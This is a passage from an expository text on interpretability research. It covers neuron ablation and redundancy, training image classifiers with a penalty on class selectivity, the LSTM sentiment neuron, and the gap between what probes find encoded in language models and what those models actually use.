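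Removing two units often did more damage than the two separate removals added together. For more than half of all the sixes, the network classified the image correctly after losing either unit 12 or unit 19, but not after losing both. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the two units represent some of the same features. That is possible, but units that detect different features could produce the same result. Suppose the network recognizes a six whenever it finds any two of three features, say a loop, a curve and a long stroke, and each unit detects a different one. The network would then still recognize a six after losing one unit, but not after losing two.

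Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because, they argue, most networks have so many spare neurons that removing a single one usually reveals little about how its importance relates to its selectivity. In the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. In the third hidden layer, which had 250 neurons, only about 70 seemed to be active at all. Removing those 70 disabled the network, and removing all the others made almost no difference. So when removing a neuron does no harm, other neurons may be able to replace it, as in the fourth layer, or it may be inactive, as many were in the third.

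They also describe the opposite case. Suppose two neurons are each on or off, and an image belongs to a certain class when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, so both would score zero on any measure of selectivity. But removing either one would reduce the network to guessing. Scoring neurons one at a time can therefore miss neurons that the network needs, as can removing them one at a time.

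Training methods affect how much a network relies on any one unit. After the 2018 study's scene classifier was retrained with 50% dropout in conv5, removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less. The retrained network's overall accuracy was two points lower, and far fewer of its units matched a visual concept. Single units in the layer before conv5 became more important to particular classes, apparently to compensate.

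Redundancy of this kind also exists in current language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies six feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that favor words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers removed nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, then tested all 64 combinations of the six. They measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved from their original values using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

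With all six neurons in place, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. One of the six could restore most of the behavior by itself, yet removing only that neuron had almost no effect. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

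### What a null result establishes

If a researcher removes one unit and no class loses accuracy, the trained network can do without that unit on those test images, given the value that replaced its activation. This is useful to an engineer who wants to shrink the network, at least if they remove only that unit. Other units may compensate when the unit is missing, so the result doesn't show that the unit is unused when it is present. Nor is the result evidence against the unit's label. Finding no change in average accuracy alone shows even less, because one class could still have lost 23 points.

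A unit can also seem less important than it is even when it has no substitute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers then examined 81 later neurons and other directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal, and when the researchers weakened that signal, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. If a neuron adds 10 points of evidence for an answer and later neurons routinely subtract 3 in response, removing it lowers the evidence by only 7 points. Judging by that result alone, other neurons seem to have compensated for the removal.

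A clear loss is easier to interpret than a null result, but it does not prove the label right either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. This loss does not show that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals, because giving them the activations they had on other capital questions hardly changed the margin. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so the model needed their usual values but apparently got no information from them about the particular city. This objection does not fully apply to the bed unit, since losing a constant signal would not obviously affect youth hostels and bedrooms in particular.

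The damage from ablating a neuron also depends on the particular trained network, so it doesn't show whether the task requires that neuron. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the feature maps from each of the two most important layers of a large image classifier, one layer at a time, and then resumed training. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy was within a point of its original level. A network that lost its bed unit might similarly learn to recognize youth hostels using other units, or develop a new bed detector. In 2020, some researchers avoided this limitation by penalizing selectivity in the training objective.

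## Training networks to have less selective neurons

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Testing that requires changing what the network learns. Ari Morcos, who had led the DeepMind experiments, did this with Matthew Leavitt at Facebook AI Research. *Selectivity considered harmful* compares image classifiers trained with a penalty on class selectivity to classifiers trained without it.

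### A penalty on selectivity

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy, which for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The pair added one term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Selectivity here is the index from the 2018 experiments, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers so that deep layers, which have more units, don't dominate. The output layer is excluded because its units must be selective for the network to classify inputs. The index changes smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary training can raise or lower it while also reducing the cross-entropy.

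The researchers choose α. If it is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive α does the opposite. At α = −1, for example, cutting mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, about as much as raising the probability of the right class from 50% to 57% would.

The 2018 results had suggested that selectivity might harm a network, in which case penalizing selectivity should improve accuracy on new images. Accuracy should fall if the network needs selective units to tell classes apart, and stay about the same if selectivity is only a by-product of training.

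### Less selectivity and more

For each value of α, the pair trained 20 networks with different random seeds, or five for ResNet50, the largest design. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity with penalty | Change in test accuracy (points) |
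|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

The gain for ResNet18, from 51.6% to 53.6%, is far larger than the uncertainty from random seeds, which was less than ±0.2 points. ResNet50 gained more than one point. But ResNet18 did best with nearly two thirds of its usual selectivity, and it did increasingly worse than an ordinary network as its mean selectivity fell below about 0.10. It seems that some selectivity helps ResNet18 but ordinary training produces too much.

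The effect of the penalty also depends on which layers it applies to, and selectivity is apparently easier to do without in early layers than in late ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes runs that penalized only the first three or only the last three layers. Reducing selectivity in the first three improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. In the last three, it improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, and only under a weak penalty, while ResNet20 lost accuracy.

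Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all four designs. In ResNet18, accuracy fell measurably even at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value tested, and was down to about 25% at α = 5. Networks trained for less selectivity (α = −2) were about six percentage points more accurate than networks trained for more (α = 2).

Accuracy may have fallen partly because the layers ran out of units. ResNet18's early layers have 64 feature maps, so if each responded to just one class, they could signal at most 64 of the 200 classes. But accuracy fell even more steeply in ResNet20, which had only ten classes to distinguish, so a shortage of units can't be the whole explanation.

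The researchers tested several less interesting explanations for the loss of accuracy. In ResNet20, the pressure for selectivity left many units permanently at zero, which might have made the network effectively smaller. Switching to an activation rule that lets negative values through at reduced strength revived all the dead units but hardly improved accuracy. At α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost five points, most of its units were still active on more than 80% of the images, so they weren't getting a high selectivity index by staying inactive on almost every image. Almost all units also changed their preferred class at least once during training, so they didn't seem to get stuck on the first class they happened to prefer.

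### Whether the selectivity only moved

A penalty on the selectivity of single units could leave a network just as selective in combinations of units. Suppose the activations of units A and B both vary between 2 and 10 with the brightness of the image, but A is always 1 higher than B on cats and 1 lower on dogs. Each unit's average for cats is close to its average for dogs, so both have a low selectivity index. Yet subtracting B from A always distinguishes cats from dogs. If the penalty turned cat units and dog units into pairs like this, it would have made selectivity harder to see without removing it.

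The pair tested for this using canonical correlation analysis. This method takes two networks' activations on the same images and finds the combinations of units in one that correlate best with combinations in the other. The resulting distance is zero if one network's activations are just a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's. Since networks with different random seeds are never exact copies, the researchers used the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 networks trained with a given penalty as a baseline. They then measured the 400 distances between these networks and the 20 trained without a penalty.

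If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should have been similar. Instead, the distances to ordinary networks were larger for every penalty on ResNet20 and for all but the weakest on ResNet18, and they grew as the penalty increased. This shows that the penalized networks represented images differently, but it doesn't show that the difference was a loss of selectivity.

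Their other test measured selectivity directly, by searching each layer for the set of mutually perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. They found the directions on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. This gives an approximate upper limit on the selectivity that any rotation of the layer could recover, and it would have detected the difference between A and B. In both ResNet18 and ResNet20, the limit fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had lost selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

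In the last two convolutional layers, however, the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the output layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so some combination of those activations has to separate the classes. Class information was still easy to read from groups of units, at least near the output. The limit is also an average over all directions in a layer, so it could fall even if a few highly selective directions remained.

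Training could also lower the index without losing any information, by adding a constant to a unit's activations. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. If training adds 10 to all its activations, the averages become 19 and 11, and the score drops to 0.27. The unit still separates dogs from everything else just as well, and the next layer can subtract the 10. The search for selective directions rules this out as a full explanation, because it subtracted each direction's lowest activation before computing the index.

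Other measures of selectivity gave similar results. One is precision, the share of a unit's top-activating images that belong to the most common class among them, counting as many images as one class has in the test set. Adding a constant to a unit's activations wouldn't change its precision, because the same images would still rank highest, but the penalty lowered precision too. The pair also trained networks with a penalty on d′, which measures how well a unit's activation distinguishes one class from the rest, and the effects on accuracy were similar.

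### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, studied the course of training to find out why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without it. They measured selectivity in ResNet-50 networks after each of 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet.

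Selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch in all four blocks of the network's layers. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the first three blocks, settling at an index of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. It stayed high in the last block, at about 0.7.

The team also ablated feature maps in networks saved at different stages of training, either in order of selectivity or in random order. In the first and third blocks, removing the most selective maps did more damage early in training than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. This pattern was less clear in the second block. Random removal was about equally harmful throughout training. But in all three blocks and at every stage, removing the most selective maps did less damage than removing maps at random. In the last block, removing the most selective maps did more damage than random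 removal.

In the more important experiment, the team switched on a strong selectivity penalty (α = −20) at different times during training, applying it to every block except the last. Networks penalized from the start were clearly less accurate than ordinary ones, even after 60 epochs of training. Networks penalized from the fifth epoch onward did almost as well as ordinary ones, although the penalty reduced their selectivity too. Starting the penalty after only one epoch was also nearly harmless, so the harm came from suppressing selectivity during the first epoch.

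Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training. A randomly initialized network behaves almost like a single linear layer, and they found that its early and late layers represented images similarly during the first few epochs. Later layers could then pass on class information from early layers with little further processing. On this view, the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training. The team presents this as speculation, and the experiments don't test it directly.

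The first epoch does not seem to be a unique opportunity either. Networks penalized for only the first four epochs caught up with ordinary ones by about epoch 20, perhaps because they developed selective units late. The penalty's strength also matters. At α = −1, it made little difference whether the penalty began at the start, at epoch five or not at all, which fits the earlier finding that moderate reductions are harmless. A very strong penalty may also hurt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to any need for selective units. The easiest way to satisfy it is for every unit to respond equally to all classes, and a network that does this early has little to build on.

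Training networks to have more selective neurons in the first few epochs, or in the first epoch alone, made the networks perform worse. If early selectivity helps, ordinary training already seems to produce about the right amount.

### Needing selective units and using them

*Selectivity considered harmful* concludes that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well. The evidence is good, at least for convolutional networks on these datasets. It is much better than the ablation evidence for judging what networks can learn, because the penalty acts during training and on all hidden layers at once.

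But ordinary networks may still use the selective units they have. A network trained under the penalty has different weights and, as the canonical correlation analysis showed, different representations, so studying it can't show what the bed unit does in a network that has one. Researchers have to intervene on the ordinary network to learn that, and removing the bed unit there lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. The pair acknowledge that penalized networks may learn different solutions and that ablating selective units can affect a trained network.

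The conclusion is also about average selectivity, which is what the penalty acts on. ResNet18 was most accurate with a mean selectivity of 0.22, and a network with that mean could still have some highly selective units among many unselective ones. Only a mean close to zero rules out more than a few such units, and the networks with means that low lost a little accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues summarize a follow-up in which the same pair found that less selective networks were more robust to naturally occurring image distortions, while more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. The best level of selectivity may therefore depend on which kinds of image changes the network will face.

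These results, like the 2018 experiments, concern only selectivity for classes, which is their most serious limit for anyone who interprets neurons. Consider a unit that detects vertical edges. Buildings have more vertical edges than most things, so the unit might average 1.2 on buildings and 1.0 on the other classes. Its selectivity index would be 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, so the penalty would hardly affect it, even though "vertical edges" might describe it perfectly. A network with almost no class selectivity could still be full of units with clear labels for edges, textures or colors.

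In 2018, Ukita found that removing units hurt performance most when those units had the strongest preference for edges at one angle (orientation selectivity), which suggests that networks do depend on them. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita also found that convolutional networks whose units had more orientation selectivity tended to do better on new images. Networks whose units are more selective for classes usually do worse.

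The two patterns are compatible. Edges at a particular angle are useful for recognizing almost anything, so losing a unit that detects them affects many classes at once, while a unit that responds to one class can help with little else. But Ukita's evidence comes from ablation and from a correlation across networks, so it has the weaknesses of both. To settle whether networks need to learn orientation-selective units, researchers would have to train networks with a penalty on orientation selectivity, like the one used on class selectivity.

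### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) draw a broader lesson from this work. They argue that interpretability researchers trust their intuitions too much and too seldom make claims that an experiment could refute. They think pictures make this worse, because a striking image makes people feel they understand the network, whether or not the image is accurate.

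Part of their evidence comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones barely changed the maps that many saliency methods produced. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. A map that highlights a cat's ears looks like a sensible explanation of why the network answered "cat" because people notice edges too.

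Leavitt and Morcos see a similar danger in pictures of what excites a neuron. These encourage people to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron does a distinct part of the network's work, and that the neuron is typical of the network. Even the first assumption can be wrong. In an example they repeat from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise, but a method that computes its ideal input might produce a plain gray square.

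Their remedy is to turn intuitions into testable predictions, using selective neurons as an example. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to yield a specific prediction. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that they do anything. A better prediction is that removing them will lower accuracy. The recommended version is more specific. If a network needs single neurons that detect curves, removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective one should reduce it more.

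An alternative to this version is that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a direction that represents curves but doesn't coincide with any single neuron should do more damage than removing the neurons. In a related comparison, the 2018 study of the bed unit found that removing single units hurt the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did. But random directions don't represent anything in particular, so this was a weaker test of the alternative than removing a curve direction would be.

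The proposed test is a clear improvement over a gallery of top images, and it avoids the problem with average accuracy by focusing on images with the relevant feature. But it gives combinations of neurons some advantage over single neurons, unless the researcher tests both on images that weren't used to find the combination. Each single neuron is itself a direction, so a researcher who searches all directions for the one that best represents curves should find one at least as selective as the best neuron.

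The test also relies on ablation to decide whether selectivity is "necessary", although Leavitt and Morcos say in the same paper that ablating single neurons can't show whether a network needs to learn selective solutions. Ablation can show whether a trained network depends on its curve neurons, which is closer to what people expect from a label such as "curve detector".

They go further than their evidence when they suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work. Their training experiments tested whether networks need selective units to reach high accuracy. Those experiments could not have refuted a claim about how a particular trained network recognizes bedrooms, because that claim makes different predictions. Hayne and colleagues followed the recommendation more closely by trying to falsify a narrower assumption, that the units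 from which a simple classifier can best predict the class are also the ones the network relies on.

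## The sentiment neuron, and the difference between encoding and use

Researchers also used a simple classifier to find the best-known neuron in a language model. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The model was given no sentiment labels, yet one of its 4,096 neurons tracked sentiment closely enough to classify movie reviews by itself. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) removed that neuron from the classifier's inputs and found that accuracy barely fell. This refuted the claim that the neuron held nearly all of the model's information about sentiment, but left open whether the model used the neuron to predict text.

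### Finding the neuron and setting it

The model is an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and carries forward a set of numbers, which this model updates after each character. To turn it into a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues had it read reviews and recorded the values of all its neurons at the end of each one. They then trained a logistic regression to convert a weighted sum of these values into a probability that the review is positive. An L1 penalty on the size of the weights pushed the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and one neuron was highly predictive on its own.

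On IMDB, a set of full-length movie reviews, the researchers classified reviews by whether this neuron's final value was above or below a threshold, and got 92.30% right. A classifier using all 4,096 neurons got 92.88%, only 0.58 points more, so the researchers suggested that this one value held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* reports a second model whose best neuron reached 92.42%, so the neuron was not an accident of one training run.

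However, the small gain does not support the team's suggestion, because the other neurons could carry the same information about sentiment. A second thermometer adds almost nothing to the first one's reading, even though it measures the temperature just as well. The only way to find out whether the other neurons carry this information is to remove the sentiment neuron.

The team also had the language model write reviews while they held the neuron at 1 or −1 for every character. One sample written with the neuron at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one written at −1 included "A waste of time and money." All the samples written at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

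These samples are the best evidence that the neuron affects what the model writes. But the team printed only a handful and gave no success rate. The samples also show only what happens when the neuron is fixed at an extreme value. In ordinary text, the model might get most of its information about sentiment from other neurons.

### The classifier without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest used the original model's published weights and four collections of reviews, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of single sentences from movie reviews. They trained a new classifier for each set of neurons they tested.

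| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. On the Stanford treebank, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the neuron sometimes hinders classification. But that is about one sentence in 900, which could easily be chance. They also deleted each of the 4,096 neurons in turn, and the most helpful deletion raised accuracy to 92.15%, but the best of 4,096 attempts will usually look good by luck alone.

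The pair then trained 1,000 classifiers for the Stanford treebank, each on a random set of 100 neurons. Most of the classifiers beat the sentiment neuron. The model's other neurons held plenty of information about sentiment, so the claim that a single neuron held almost all of it was wrong.

Still, if one neuron does about as well as 100 others, that is a notable concentration of information. The comparison also favors the random sets, because a classifier with 100 inputs has 100 weights to adjust. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a classifier could recognize parts of speech from subsets of BERT's neurons. The classifier reached 92% with 100 random neurons, compared with 95% to 98% with sets of 100 that four selection methods had picked as the most relevant. Doing worse than 100 random neurons is therefore weak evidence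 against a single neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest found other single neurons that rivaled the sentiment neuron, which may explain some of the random sets' success. If 40 of the 4,096 neurons were nearly as good, a random set would contain one of them on average. The sentiment neuron would then not be unique, but sentiment would still be concentrated in about 1% of the neurons.

### One word at the end

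In another experiment, the pair added one word to the end of every test sentence. With "Wonderful" added, accuracy on the Stanford treebank fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the sentences are positive, so the classifier was apparently labeling nearly all of them positive. With "Terrible" added, accuracy fell to 72.16%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. Adding one "Wonderful" to them made little difference to accuracy, but adding ten cut it to 50.30%.

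Classifiers were much more robust when they used each neuron's average over the whole text (mean pooling) instead of its final value. On the Stanford treebank, their accuracy was 89.13% with "Wonderful" added and 89.02% with "Terrible" added. On the original sentences, though, mean pooling was less accurate than using the final value, at 88.03%.

This experiment used all the neurons, so it does not test the sentiment neuron directly, but it is relevant to the neuron's label. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, and OpenAI noted that words such as "horrendous" shift it sharply. Such a neuron should rise after "Wonderful" regardless of the preceding text. "Sentiment of the latest text" is therefore probably a better label than "sentiment of the review". That label also fits a model whose only task is to predict the next character.

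### What retraining hides

Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion. A classifier that relied on the sentiment neuron might fail without it, but a newly trained one can put weight on other neurons that carry the same information, like the redundant units in image networks. The high accuracy after the deletion therefore shows that other neurons also carried the information, but not that the original classifier could do without the sentiment neuron.

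Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, measured how large this difference can be. They trained classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from the neurons of LSTM translation and language models, then ranked the neurons by their weights in the classifier. For a German-to-English translation model, the classifier was right 93.6% of the time with all neurons, but only 15.7% of the time when all but the lowest-ranked 10% were set to zero. A new classifier trained on just those low-ranked neurons was right 77.1% of the time, so they held useful information even though the first classifier made little use of it.

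Removing particular neurons without retraining the model is the only way to test whether it needs them to use what it has already learned, as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also points out.

A further gap in the evidence on the sentiment neuron is that the classifier is not part of the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions left the model unchanged, so it would have written the same reviews before and after them. To test whether the model uses the neuron, researchers would have to ablate it inside the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next character, especially in words of praise or complaint. Neither team reports such a test.

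*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test on an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. The model had to prefer the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. The researchers set each of the model's 1,300 neurons to zero in turn, without retraining. Zeroing one neuron lowered accuracy on these sentences from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing another lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the second noun plural.

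Yet a classifier could tell whether the subject was singular or plural without using those two neurons. This worked for several words after the subject, until the second noun arrived and the other neurons began tracking that noun instead. Removing either of the two neurons did little harm on simple sentences. So a model can depend on particular neurons for harder cases even when the same information is available elsewhere for a while. The sentiment neuron might be similar, but we can't tell from the deletion results.

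A stronger test both switches off and amplifies the neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, did this with three models that recognize emotions in speech. Switching off the neurons they had selected for an emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion, and amplifying them pushed the models' answers toward it.

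### Ranking neurons by what they encode

Researchers train classifiers called probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. A probe can also rank neurons by how much they contribute to recognizing a property such as tense. Researchers commonly checked these rankings by training the same kind of probe on only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out two problems with this. High accuracy may come from a good probe instead of a good ranking, and even a good ranking shows only where information is encoded, not whether the model uses it.

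The pair compared three ways of ranking the 768 dimensions of a layer's output in a multilingual version of BERT:

- The linear method, from Dalvi and colleagues, uses the weights of a linear classifier.
- The Gaussian method assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, and adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that helps its classifier most.
- The method they call Probeless trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by how much their average values differ between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words.

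To separate the effect of the rankings from that of the probes, Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, in its original order and in reverse, and also tested a random order. Only about half of the 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer gave the expected result, in which every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons, and in others the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. Comparing accuracy alone would have favored the wrong ranking in these cases.

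One reason is memorization. When the pair gave words random labels, the Gaussian classifier was better at learning those too, relative to its accuracy on the real task. A probe that memorizes which words are verbs can score well without finding anything general in the neurons. This is a real danger with parts of speech, because in the German data that Dalvi and colleagues used, giving each known word its most common tag was right 89.3% of the time.

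The rankings still had some value. With the same classifier, top-ranked neurons usually did better than random ones, and random ones better than bottom-ranked ones. For small sets, even the linear classifier did better with neurons selected by the Gaussian method than with those selected by its own ranking.

### Testing what the model uses

To test whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and let the later layers produce a word. A successful change would alter only the property being tested. For tense, it would turn "sleeps" into "slept" but not "rested".

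Surprisingly, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not increase errors in most cases. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or stray punctuation instead of another form of the same word.

They then tried shifting the neurons. To change a word from masculine to feminine, they moved each selected neuron's value toward its average for feminine words, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons on the Probeless ranking produced the same word with the other gender 37% of the time. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never changed the gender this way and caused errors only 1% of the time. A researcher who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model didn't use these neurons.

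The Gaussian ranking had been the best at picking small sets of informative neurons for probes, but Probeless usually changed the model's output more successfully and with fewer neurons. For Spanish number in the last layer, Probeless succeeded 40% of the time by changing 80 neurons, compared with 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 140. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same.

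The evidence for this conclusion is good, but the comparison between rankings is also flawed. Probeless chooses the neurons whose averages differ most between the two groups of words, and the intervention shifts each neuron by an amount that depends on that difference. The intervention therefore moves Probeless's neurons furthest, which gives the method an advantage whether or not the model relies on those neurons more. The pair had found a similar problem with probes, where the test favors the method it most resembles.

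The shifts were also large. The highest-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between its two averages, probably well beyond its usual range. As with the sentiment neuron held at 1 or −1, the result shows that later layers respond to these neurons, but not how much those layers depend on them in ordinary text.

### Removing neurons from a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues got a very different result when they zeroed neurons. Besides their experiments with classifiers, they removed neurons from the translation models themselves, again without retraining. They ranked the neurons without labels. For each language pair, they trained three models on different parts of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models. They reasoned that a neuron is probably important if several models learn it independently.

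Setting the top 50 neurons (about 2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, which scores translations out of 100 by comparing them with human ones. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 0.5 points. The difference shows that these models depended heavily on a small group of neurons.

Several things could explain why removing hundreds of neurons did so little damage to BERT. Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word in its input, which is much easier than translating a sentence. They also ranked neurons by a single grammatical property, not by general importance. Dalvi and colleagues also did less damage when they removed neurons ranked by part of speech, though still more than when they removed neurons from the bottom of their general ranking. Finally, BERT is a transformer, while the translation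 models are LSTMs.

The translation result shows that some neurons matter far more than others, which Morcos and colleagues had also found in image classifiers. Some of the top-ranked neurons had a clear label, such as the position of a word in the sentence. But neurons were ranked by how well they recurred across models, so the experiment cannot show that having a clear label makes a neuron important.

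### Sentiment in later models

Most later language models are transformers, in which researchers have looked for sentiment in directions instead of single neurons. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They looked for sentiment directions in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Five methods gave similar directions, each spread over many dimensions.

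Differences in architecture may explain this difference from the sentiment neuron. An LSTM updates each of its numbers separately, which Radford and colleagues thought might lead it to keep a concept in one of them. Transformer layers read from the residual stream through weighted sums, so the design doesn't favor any one dimension of the stream.

Tigges and colleagues also ran the kind of test that was missing for the sentiment neuron. When they removed the sentiment direction, a model classifying sentences from the Stanford treebank lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A loss that large would take a model from 90% accuracy on a two-way choice to about 60%. The model gave the answers itself, without a new classifier that could find the information elsewhere, so this is good evidence that it used the direction. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a similar direction from three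 newer models lowered accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A single direction may still be too simple a description. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether the way a writer uses sentiment changes how a model represents it.

Even when information is present, a model may fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but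 swapping those activations did not change the answer.

The gap between encoding and use also affects anyone who reads top-activating examples to choose what to change in a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found this gap in features that a second network learns as a replacement for neurons. Features that responded to a clear pattern in the text rarely had a clear effect on what the model wrote. One responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing useful or made the model repeat "school". Steering worked two to three times as well when the researchers kept only features with a measurable effect on the output.

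Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, found that a prompt's wording can affect how well a model uses the sentiment information it encodes. The model they studied encoded sentiment consistently across prompts, but some prompts only weakly activated the components that turn this information into an answer. Amplifying those components improved the model's classifications without retraining.

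## The BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

The sentiment neuron became well known through tests on reviews, the kind of text its model had been trained to predict. Those tests cannot show what the neuron responds to in a novel or a news report. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the same BERT neurons on four collections of text and found that a label that seemed obvious on one collection often failed on another. They also found that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, which is a separate and arguably worse problem.

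### Neuron 221

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token in every layer. It also adds a special token at the start, whose vector in the last layer researchers often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of the 768 numbers in this vector a neuron. Each neuron therefore has one activation per sentence, so a researcher can sort the sentences in a corpus (a collection of text) by a neuron's activation and read those with the highest values.

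The four corpora were quite different from each other. One consisted of questions posted on Quora. Another, QNLI, is a standard test set that pairs questions with passages from Wikipedia. BERT was trained on the other two, Wikipedia itself and BookCorpus, a collection of novels.

In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about song titles. In the Wikipedia passages, they described historical events with their dates. In the novels, they fit neither description.

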